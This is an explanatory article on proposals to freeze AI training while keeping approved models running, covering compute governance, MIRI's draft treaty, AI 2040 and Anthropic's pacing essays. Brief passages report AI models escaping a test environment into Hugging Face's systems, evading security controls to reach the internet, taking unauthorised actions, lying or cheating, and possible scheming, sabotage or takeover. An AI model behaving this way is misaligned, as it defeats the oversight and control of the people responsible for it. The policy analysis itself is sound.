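# Frozen model whitelists: allowing approved AI models to run while banning new frontier training

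## What a frozen list of AI models is

A frozen model whitelist is a rule that lets data centres run only a fixed list of existing AI models and forbids anyone to train new frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best now available. If the list holds models A and B, a data centre may use either to answer requests from as many customers as it can serve. It may not train a new frontier model, C, or run C if somebody trains it elsewhere. People who favour such a freeze want AI systems to stop growing more capable for a while, without taking away the systems the public already uses.

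A current AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for any input. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the part of AI development that needs the most computing power. The amount needed depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how often the developer reuses that data. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which trains the existing model further to improve, for example, its reasoning or conduct. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer a customer's request, without changing the weights.

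A whitelist depends on the fact that running a model doesn't change its weights. Model A has the same weights after a billion answers as on the day it went on the list, so an authority can identify it exactly by them. Even an afternoon of post-training changes the weights, and on a strict reading the result is no longer model A.

Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The similar term FLOPS means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster as typical figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters take longer because chips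 spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

### Why regulators start from chips

Governments that want to restrain AI can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which are files or ideas that people can easily copy. Sastry and colleagues name four properties of chips that explain this. Outsiders can detect large-scale AI work because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips from buyers. Officials can count chips and measure the computation they perform. Finally, a handful of companies control the crucial steps in the chip supply chain.

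That concentration persists in 2026. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. The paper cites the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Less is known about where the chips are located. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, accounts for only 15% of the chips.

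According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, how computing power is split between training and inference. Enforcing a whitelist requires more, because inspectors must also know which model is being used for inference. Controls on chips also work poorly against some dangers. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, but they accept that specialised models that need little computing power, such as those for military use, could still pose major risks.

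### A list, a ceiling or an inference-only rule

There are at least three ways to freeze the frontier through chips, and they differ in what they leave people free to do.

A permitted list determines which models the chips may run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, distinguishes an allowlist, which permits only approved models, from a blocklist, which permits every model that an authority has not prohibited. A new model therefore needs approval before it may run only under an allowlist. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leans towards the allowlist because nobody can reliably show what a model is unable to do.

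His purpose is narrower than a freeze, though. He wants to keep chips from running models that could do forbidden AI research, so he would approve models based on what they cannot do, whereas a frozen list approves them by date. The two tests could produce very different lists. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase that May. Claude would probably be on a list of every model in service on a given day, but probably not on a list of models that cannot help with AI research.

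A training ceiling limits how much computation may go into a training run and leaves existing models alone. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets such ceilings, including one on the post-training of models that predate the agreement. The draft also contains a whitelist, but of training methods rather than models. Runs large enough for an international authority to monitor may use only approved methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so a fixed ceiling soon permits models it was meant to prevent.

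An inference-only rule governs how companies use all their computing power. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes such a rule as its simplest option. Frontier companies would have to use 100% of their computing power on inference for outside customers and leave idle whatever they cannot use that way. The group regards the rule as a stopgap and admits two weaknesses: companies might generate training data early and save it, and their engineers would continue to make inference more efficient.

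| Activity | Permitted list with a training ban | Training ceiling | Inference-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling answers from a listed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selling answers from an existing model that is off the list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Using an existing model for the company's own research | Yes, if it is on the list | Yes | No |
| Post-training an existing model | No, because the new weights are off the list | Yes, up to a limit | No |
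| Training a small new model | Yes, but monitored data centres may not run it | Yes | No |
| Training a new frontier model | No | No | No |

The row on a company's own research matters because a permitted list alone would let the company use thousands of copies of model A to develop better algorithms for when the freeze ends. An inference-only rule forbids this, because it lets the company run models only for outside customers, and the company does not count as one. But only the list can take an existing model out of service. If model B turns out to be good at helping people build weapons, a ceiling on new training would not stop people from using it.

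A list also needs a training ban beside it. Without one, a developer could train model C, store the weights and wait.

### A specimen regime

The idea has no single founding text, but its parts recur across the proposals. In their plainest form they make five rules:

1. The list. On a fixed date an authority publishes a list of existing AI models and identifies each by its exact weights. Declared data centres may run these models and no others. The authority adds nothing while the freeze lasts.
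2. The training ban. Nobody may carry out a frontier training run. Post-training a listed model produces new weights, so the result falls outside the list.
3. Declared sites. Anyone who holds more than a set number of AI chips declares where they are and what they run.
4. Checks. Inspectors confirm that declared chips run only listed models, and they search for chips that nobody has declared.
5. Penalties. Operators who break the rules face fines, the loss of their chips or the closure of the site. Governments that shelter them face consequences that the other parties have agreed in advance.

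Koopmanschap and Barten divide any international AI agreement into commitments, an institution that enforces them and the technical means of checking compliance. Rules 1 and 2 are commitments, rules 3 and 4 depend on technical means, and rule 5 requires an institution with the authority to punish violations. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare a regime of this kind to income tax, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. They think each part fails without the others, because people ignore rules that aren't enforced and are tempted to cheat in secret when enforcement lacks verification.

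These five sample rules are deliberately minimal. Read strictly, rule 1 would stop a university with a large declared cluster from running a small model that its own biologists had trained to sort microscope images. A real regime would very likely adopt a rule Scher mentions, which allows any model below a certain size. Rule 2 needs a number, or some other test, to define where the frontier begins. The rules could bind one country or many. They also leave out three things that Anthropic thinks a credible pause has to specify: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

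### Where the idea comes from

Calls to stop training came before the idea of a list. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Under that proposal, GPT-4 itself could have stayed in service. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* covered the letter on the day that the British government published a white paper on AI promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

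The pieces of a whitelist appeared in 2025, mostly in work on how states could verify compliance with a treaty. In June, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raised the possibility of restricting chips to models that an international authority has approved, for inference or for training. In September, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls to stop training runs above a ceiling. Under one of these controls, model locking, chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody can run the model outside authorised hardware without a key from an oversight body. In October, the Future of Life Institute made another, broader public demand, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety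 Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. MIRI's draft treaty followed in November.

A December 2025 research note about cryptographic checks on chip use suggests running white-listed models during a pause. The note first considers the crudest way to verify a pause, which is to switch the chips off or destroy them and confirm that the data centres draw little power. It objects that people may be attached to their AI assistants, which may also be worth a lot of money. It argues that a pause would need less political will if owners could keep running inference, perhaps only on white-listed models, and inspectors could verify that the chips did nothing else.

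The note assumes that a large amount of inference on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, is not frightening. It acknowledges that this could be false if owners use the outputs to train something stronger, people use the model maliciously, or the model itself is scheming. Each of these exceptions is a bigger concern for a list of models from late 2026. The note also suggests that the cryptography may be unnecessary. A simpler plan would be to put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each chip together.

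In 2026 the AI companies joined the discussion, though they asked for less. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from a way to slow or pause frontier development, and wrote that it expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Straits Times covered this in *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), a stronger headline than the text supports. The article also reported that White House officials and others in the industry saw the proposal as an attempt to slow rivals, using safety as a pretext.

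In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Its 1,224 initial signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The commentator Zvi, who supports the statement and reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare mechanisms and had not called for any change of pace now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause."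 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went a little further the next day, saying he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

More detailed requests followed. The AI Futures Project, which had recently published an international plan called AI 2040, then addressed what the US government could do alone. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

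No frozen model whitelist is in force anywhere as of early December 2026, and no treaty bans frontier training. In November, Gan (2026) was still working out in *Agreements Have a Clock* what an agreement to pause would need before rival powers could sustain it. The closest official practice is in the United States, where the government restricts individual models. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the Trump administration forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were deciding which finished models could be released and when, but the companies remained free to train new ones and did so.

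## The case for stopping training and keeping current models in service

American officials now restrict finished models. Supporters of a freeze would instead restrict new training, because they think the worst danger comes from models that nobody has trained yet. The fullest version of their case is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people in every kind of mental work) until somebody knows how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, say it would halt dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications."

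### Why the next models and not the present ones

Engineers do not program a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from its hundreds of billions of weights what it will do in situations unlike those in its training. This matters more as models get better at long tasks, since a system that can pursue a goal for days may pursue one its developer never intended. Getting AI systems to reliably pursue the intended goals is called the alignment problem, and the MIRI researchers point out that companies have not solved much easier versions of it. Users can still word requests to get output the developer tried to forbid, and models sometimes lie to users or cheat at their tasks. People notice such failures in present systems and carry on, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody able to correct it.

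MIRI would prefer to ban models according to what they can do, but it settles for banning large training runs because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This uncertainty is also a reason to favour models already in service, which people have at least had time to observe. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's July 2026 announcement of its AI 2040 plan put the chance of extinction or lost human control at 98% if the leading laboratories carry on as they have. He wanted to dissolve the laboratories and ban all new models, but he was willing to let companies keep offering widely used models because he thought those probably could not contribute to a loss of control, however anyone combined them.

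The argument also depends on stopping training before any company builds a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, on this view, governments could no longer leave existing models alone and would have to control inference as well as training. MIRI expects controls on inference to be more invasive.

### What sparing current models would gain politically

A halt has to include almost every country. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Other governments therefore need a reason to join, and a halt that leaves existing AI running can offer them continued use of it, which a treaty that switched off every chip could not. Under the draft, countries that accept inspection may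 keep their AI chips, buy more and keep running AI services. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stay out. MIRI compares this to nuclear safeguards, under which states without nuclear weapons may have reactors if inspectors can confirm that the use is peaceful.

Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer in one way, because anyone who then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving other countries plenty of time to intervene. If the chips survive, a breakout could be quick. MIRI nevertheless decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth losing everything the chips do now, and describes its choice as a balance between political viability and effectiveness.

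It is hard to say how much opposition this would avoid. Users would lose little on the day a freeze began, but investors could lose a lot, because AI companies' share prices reflect the growth people expect from future models. AI 2040 also begins with a pause in training, and commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated how the market would react. One guessed that the pause would cause a stock-market crash 30% to 50% as large as a decision to dismantle the whole AI chip industry would, because investors could not be sure that training would ever resume. Another thought the odds behind that guess were perhaps twice as high as they should be. These are offhand estimates, but they suggest that a freeze would protect users much better than shareholders.

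The AI Futures Project itself expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, according to *Executive summary*, a reader's unofficial digest of AI 2040 that quotes the plan at length. MIRI accepts that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI supports its claim about political viability with reasoning about incentives and arms control precedents, which is weaker evidence than a poll or a negotiation would be.

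### The MIRI draft, article by article

The draft puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition. They are the first members of its Executive Council, and either can veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, whether in initial training or later fine-tuning. Any further training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training. Writing better instructions for a model does not count as training, because its weights stay the same. Article IV sets different rules for runs of different sizes.

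| Computation in the run | Training a new model | Post-training, including any training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The technical body may make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and this work may go above 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

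MIRI set the upper limit slightly below the frontier at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The draft would leave these models in use. Developers had already published the weights of many of them, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them. The draft sets a separate, lower limit on post-training because governments could still stop people from making large changes to the models.

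The result would come close to a frozen list. The most capable models anyone could lawfully run would probably be those trained before the treaty took effect, because new general-purpose models would have to stay under a ceiling that the old ones had already passed. This would last until better algorithms let a small training run match an old large one.

However, the draft allows further training of old models, which a strict frozen list would not. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, a cluster of 1,600 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 18 hours, so a company could, with approval, give model A a fair amount of further training. The limit also applies to each run separately, so inspectors would have to watch for developers who split one large job into several smaller ones.

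Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the government responsible reports the training code, the data and the expected amount of computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, and both sides must agree to the run in writing. The technical body may later ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause.

The AI Technique Whitelist approves methods, such as network architectures, training algorithms and ways of preparing data, rather than models. A laboratory could therefore train ten new models by approved methods, stay under the ceiling and run them all. Model A could stay in service even if its developer had used an unlisted method, because the list applies only to new training. One purpose of the list is to expose secret research, since an unfamiliar algorithm in a laboratory's training code would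 be evidence that somebody had been developing new ones.

Another version of the treaty text, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such list. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Article IV of this version also allows a training run to go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. The November draft requires written approval every time.

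Article V requires anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it at a declared site, and gives governments 120 days to find and register all such clusters. MIRI set the threshold low enough that an undeclared cluster would need about two years to reach the banned training level. Owners keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

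The notes to this article, both in the draft and at If Anyone Builds It, permit the continued use of existing AI. Monitoring would confirm that data centres do only non-AI work or permitted AI work "like running old models." The article itself grants no right to run any particular model. Old models may run because the treaty does not forbid it, whereas a whitelist would name the permitted models and forbid all others. Article VI lets factories keep making AI chips under supervision, though the Executive Council may limit annual production to replacements and modest expansion.

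Article VII lets data centres keep running old models only if they accept continuous checks on how they use their chips. The notes give running existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. But if the technical body cannot be sure enough that no one is using the chips for banned work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A gap in the inspectors' methods could therefore take a popular service offline even if its operator had done nothing wrong.

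MIRI acknowledges in the same notes that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous research by an old one. It thought this tolerable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is already dated. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the models in service when a freeze begins may be useful for the research that the treaty is meant to stop. An authority could leave such models off a whitelist. MIRI's technical work has since moved in this direction. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a system that could verify, among other things, that only whitelisted models are deployed.

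### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computation alone ineffective, so Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

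MIRI worries that as algorithms gradually improve, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters, until even consumer computers became dangerous. It doubts that governments could monitor those computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. A sudden advance could also undermine the treaty with little warning. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also develop a quite different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips.

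These are serious problems for the five-rule regime sketched earlier, which has no rule on research. Restricting research has drawbacks too, and MIRI concedes that it is "normally a bad idea." Article IX would have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because it estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. It cites American nuclear law as a precedent, since that law treats certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but notes that the rule's constitutionality is unsettled.

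### The training pause in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story of how the AI Futures Project thinks governments should act. In the story, governments delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders in the story make only good decisions, while all other governments behave realistically, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

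Plan A's new policy starts in 2029, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi's review of the plan. China and the United States declare their computing infrastructure, and then the world stops all new training runs. *Executive summary* describes this as happening "probably via something like inference-only verification." Data centres could keep running existing models during the pause. Because these checks distinguish inference from training, the pause does not need a list of named models, and neither does the MIRI draft.

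The pause has no fixed length. It continues while governments negotiate the rules for resuming training. They would need much of that time anyway to prepare the monitoring equipment, and Alexander expects that work to take one or two years. He puts the renewed push to train more capable models in the early 2030s, so the pause probably lasts a few years at most.

When training resumes, the existing companies train models in data centres that both governments can audit. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when AI has reached roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They then put vast numbers of these models to work on alignment. Around 2040, if people have become very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the plan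 allows the halt at human level to continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project.

This later halt resembles a frozen whitelist more than the opening pause does, because it could last many years and people would depend on the frozen models for most of their research. However, MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, whereas the AI Futures Project wants to stop afterwards.

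### Where the two plans part

The plans stop at different points because they have different purposes. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence for as long as alignment remains unsolved, possibly for decades. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers." He wants the growth advanced AI could bring and regards a pause as a way to get it safely.

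Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can help to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project would confine human-level models to guarded data centres, have other AI systems watch them, and use the models' research even before anyone fully trusted them. MIRI calls a similar idea an irresponsible gamble, arguing that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Soares, who also works at MIRI, made much the same argument in a comment that Zvi reprinted. He called AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but expected people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers.

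MIRI also wants a longer halt. It accepts that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is and that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can always end it early. It would lift the restrictions only once certain conditions were met, such as years of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse. The AI Futures Project worries more that the agreement would collapse. It thinks even a well-run indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another dangerous race. It would therefore use the years of cooperation to make progress.

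The two plans take nearly opposite approaches to research. MIRI would forbid people to publish, teach or fund banned research. Under AI 2040's "Total Research Transparency," frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, though they would keep the weights private. Governments could then see a worrying technique and agree to ban it, and companies would have less reason to invest in discoveries they had to share. But openness would also spread any dangerous discovery before a ban could take effect. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a podcast host wrote that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, had conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. When another commenter asked for secrecy instead, a co-author of the plan replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge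 AI risks.

Either approach would need regulators who can recognise an important advance. Another commenter doubted that they could. In his hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a smoother user experience, and its model then seems a little more intelligent, though the usual tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of complaints about bias and the environment, and by the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. He guessed that such rules could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and he trusted governments much more to control physical objects such as chips.

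The AI Futures Project does not rule out a longer halt. *Executive summary* quotes its advice that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to hold and doubt that more capable AI would do much for safety in the early years. The project's preferred version of Plan S would stop making frontier AI more capable for several years while the world plans, then resume. This is close to a frozen whitelist with a planned end. Soares thinks AI 2040 could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

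## The case for a different restraint, slower or stricter

Many people who expect the next AI models to be dangerous would still not choose a lasting freeze that keeps today's models running. Some want training to continue at a slower pace, partly because they think researchers will need better models to make AI safe. Others want stricter limits, because a freeze would leave in place the chips, and perhaps some of the models, that worry them.

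### Four ways to slow training in one country

The AI Futures Project wrote its August proposals for a US government that wants to act before it has a deal with China. It offers four options and recommends starting with the simplest, then moving to harder ones as officials learn how to run them. It recommends using either the second or the third option, but not both.

The first is the inference-only rule, under which companies use 100% of their computing power to serve outside customers. This comes closest to a frozen list, and the group thinks the government could impose it almost immediately. It calls the rule a stopgap because it wants training to resume once better controls are ready. A halt in one country also couldn't last long. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because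 Chinese companies rely on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The rule also leaves no computing power for safety research. The group would like to reserve some, but auditors would then have to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much research does both.

The second option deals with that problem through publication. For example, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and they would publish the code and results of that research. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 to develop better models in private. It could try to improve its models on the 25,000 safety chips, but it would fund that work alone and every competitor would benefit. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, to limit the loss if companies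 misused all of it, and raise it once the publication rules worked. Companies could also cheat through their customers, by paying another firm to generate training data with their model or by training on records of customers' conversations. The group would forbid both and put auditors inside the companies.

Under the third option, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train new models and sell them at once, so customers would get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to help build the next one. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or give its successor its own goals. The rule would have little effect if AI does not speed up AI research much, so people who doubt that speedup have less reason to object.

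The fourth option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company's work was to lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require companies to keep that risk below a limit. In the group's example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of takeover, and the rule reduces it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the limit would be roughly 1% per company per month, and the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group admits that this is enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

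A risk ceiling would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, whereas the other options would only slow the company down. But the ceiling would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked.

In August the group called this option its best guess at the ideal system, but Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that by 1 December it no longer wanted to use it for the time being. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could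 without losing. The group, which designed these alternatives to a halt, now wants to start with a halt that covers research as well as training.

### What the AI companies have proposed and done

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the fullest case for pacing from inside a leading company. Amodei argues for pacing because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because the July attack on Hugging Face showed him what a swarm of badly aligned AI agents will do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training."

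Amodei (2026) rejects a halt more bluntly in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies can build AI safely.

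The essay outlines a law with five parts. The first three are risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The fourth is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. This is a shorter version of the nine-month rule. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the fifth would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

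Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

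Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland expects less from it. In his group's model of AI progress, the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry would postpone it by about two months. These are median estimates with very wide uncertainty, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

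Readers also wondered how much Anthropic had given up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to post-training them. Another thought that an employee would expose a sham pause, and a third noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. A frozen list would reduce this doubt because it would forbid the post-training too.

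Other pauses followed specific failures. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, Lotz reported. Anthropic briefly stopped some training and cybersecurity tests after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume.

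On 6 December Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added, "we should try," according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) described the condition as a verifiable global freeze. Amodei's tone, at least, had changed from the week before, when he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He still doubts that a joint halt would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

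Amodei thinks a general slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would hold China back with security measures and export controls, while China limited its own AI because the Communist Party saw it as a threat. But trying to restrict China's supply of chips makes it harder to win the cooperation he requires for a pause. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper had already called his September essay a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have made a small start on cooperation, and Amodei's second essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

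### Why pacers would reject a frozen list

These proposals discuss pauses in general, but their objections also apply to a frozen list. The AI Futures Project argued in August that extra time is most useful late in AI development, when models are strong enough to help with alignment and haste is most dangerous. A list that froze the models of 2026 would give researchers years of help from those models but none from better ones. The Institute for Progress would wait until automated AI research passed a threshold that posed severe risks. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff into running models, building applications or improving safety.

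Supporters of a list could answer that people may recognise the right moment to act too late. The AI Futures Project itself warned that by the time everyone agrees that AI has fully automated coding, it may have passed more dangerous milestones, and the government may have changed its mind about acting. Supporters could also cite Amodei's September essay, in which he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A frozen list would keep all of those models available for study.

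How much time researchers need is a separate dispute. Amodei believes that with the right choices companies can make the risks very small. If he is right, a long freeze would delay new medicines and other benefits for little extra safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an international agreement. On that view, six-week delays and 90-day waits are far too short.

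Pacers can also object that a list is crude. Suppose a company learns how to train a model that is no more capable than model A but much more honest. A strict list would keep model A in service and ban its safer replacement. Both a risk ceiling and Amodei's proposed power to block models would allow the replacement, but somebody would have to decide that it was safer. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid such contested judgements, given the present state of risk assessment. An inspector who checks weights against a list does not have to make them, but some improvements would have to wait unless the authority made exceptions.

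### Removing the chips

If governments let companies keep their chips through a long freeze, somebody could break the agreement and use them for training. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, which is 100 times the limit MIRI's draft would set on training runs. Those chips are only about 0.5% of the frontier chips Epoch AI has counted. A working training run would also need data, code and engineers, but the owners of large data centres already have them.

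The AI Futures Project calls chips that an agreement keeps away from AI development "dry tinder". When the agreement ends, companies could start training on all of them at once, and AI might advance faster than if nobody had paused. The problem gets worse if factories keep making chips during the freeze. AI 2040 therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if the deal collapsed. The group considers this less important for a freeze in one country, which would probably be too short for many unused chips to pile up.

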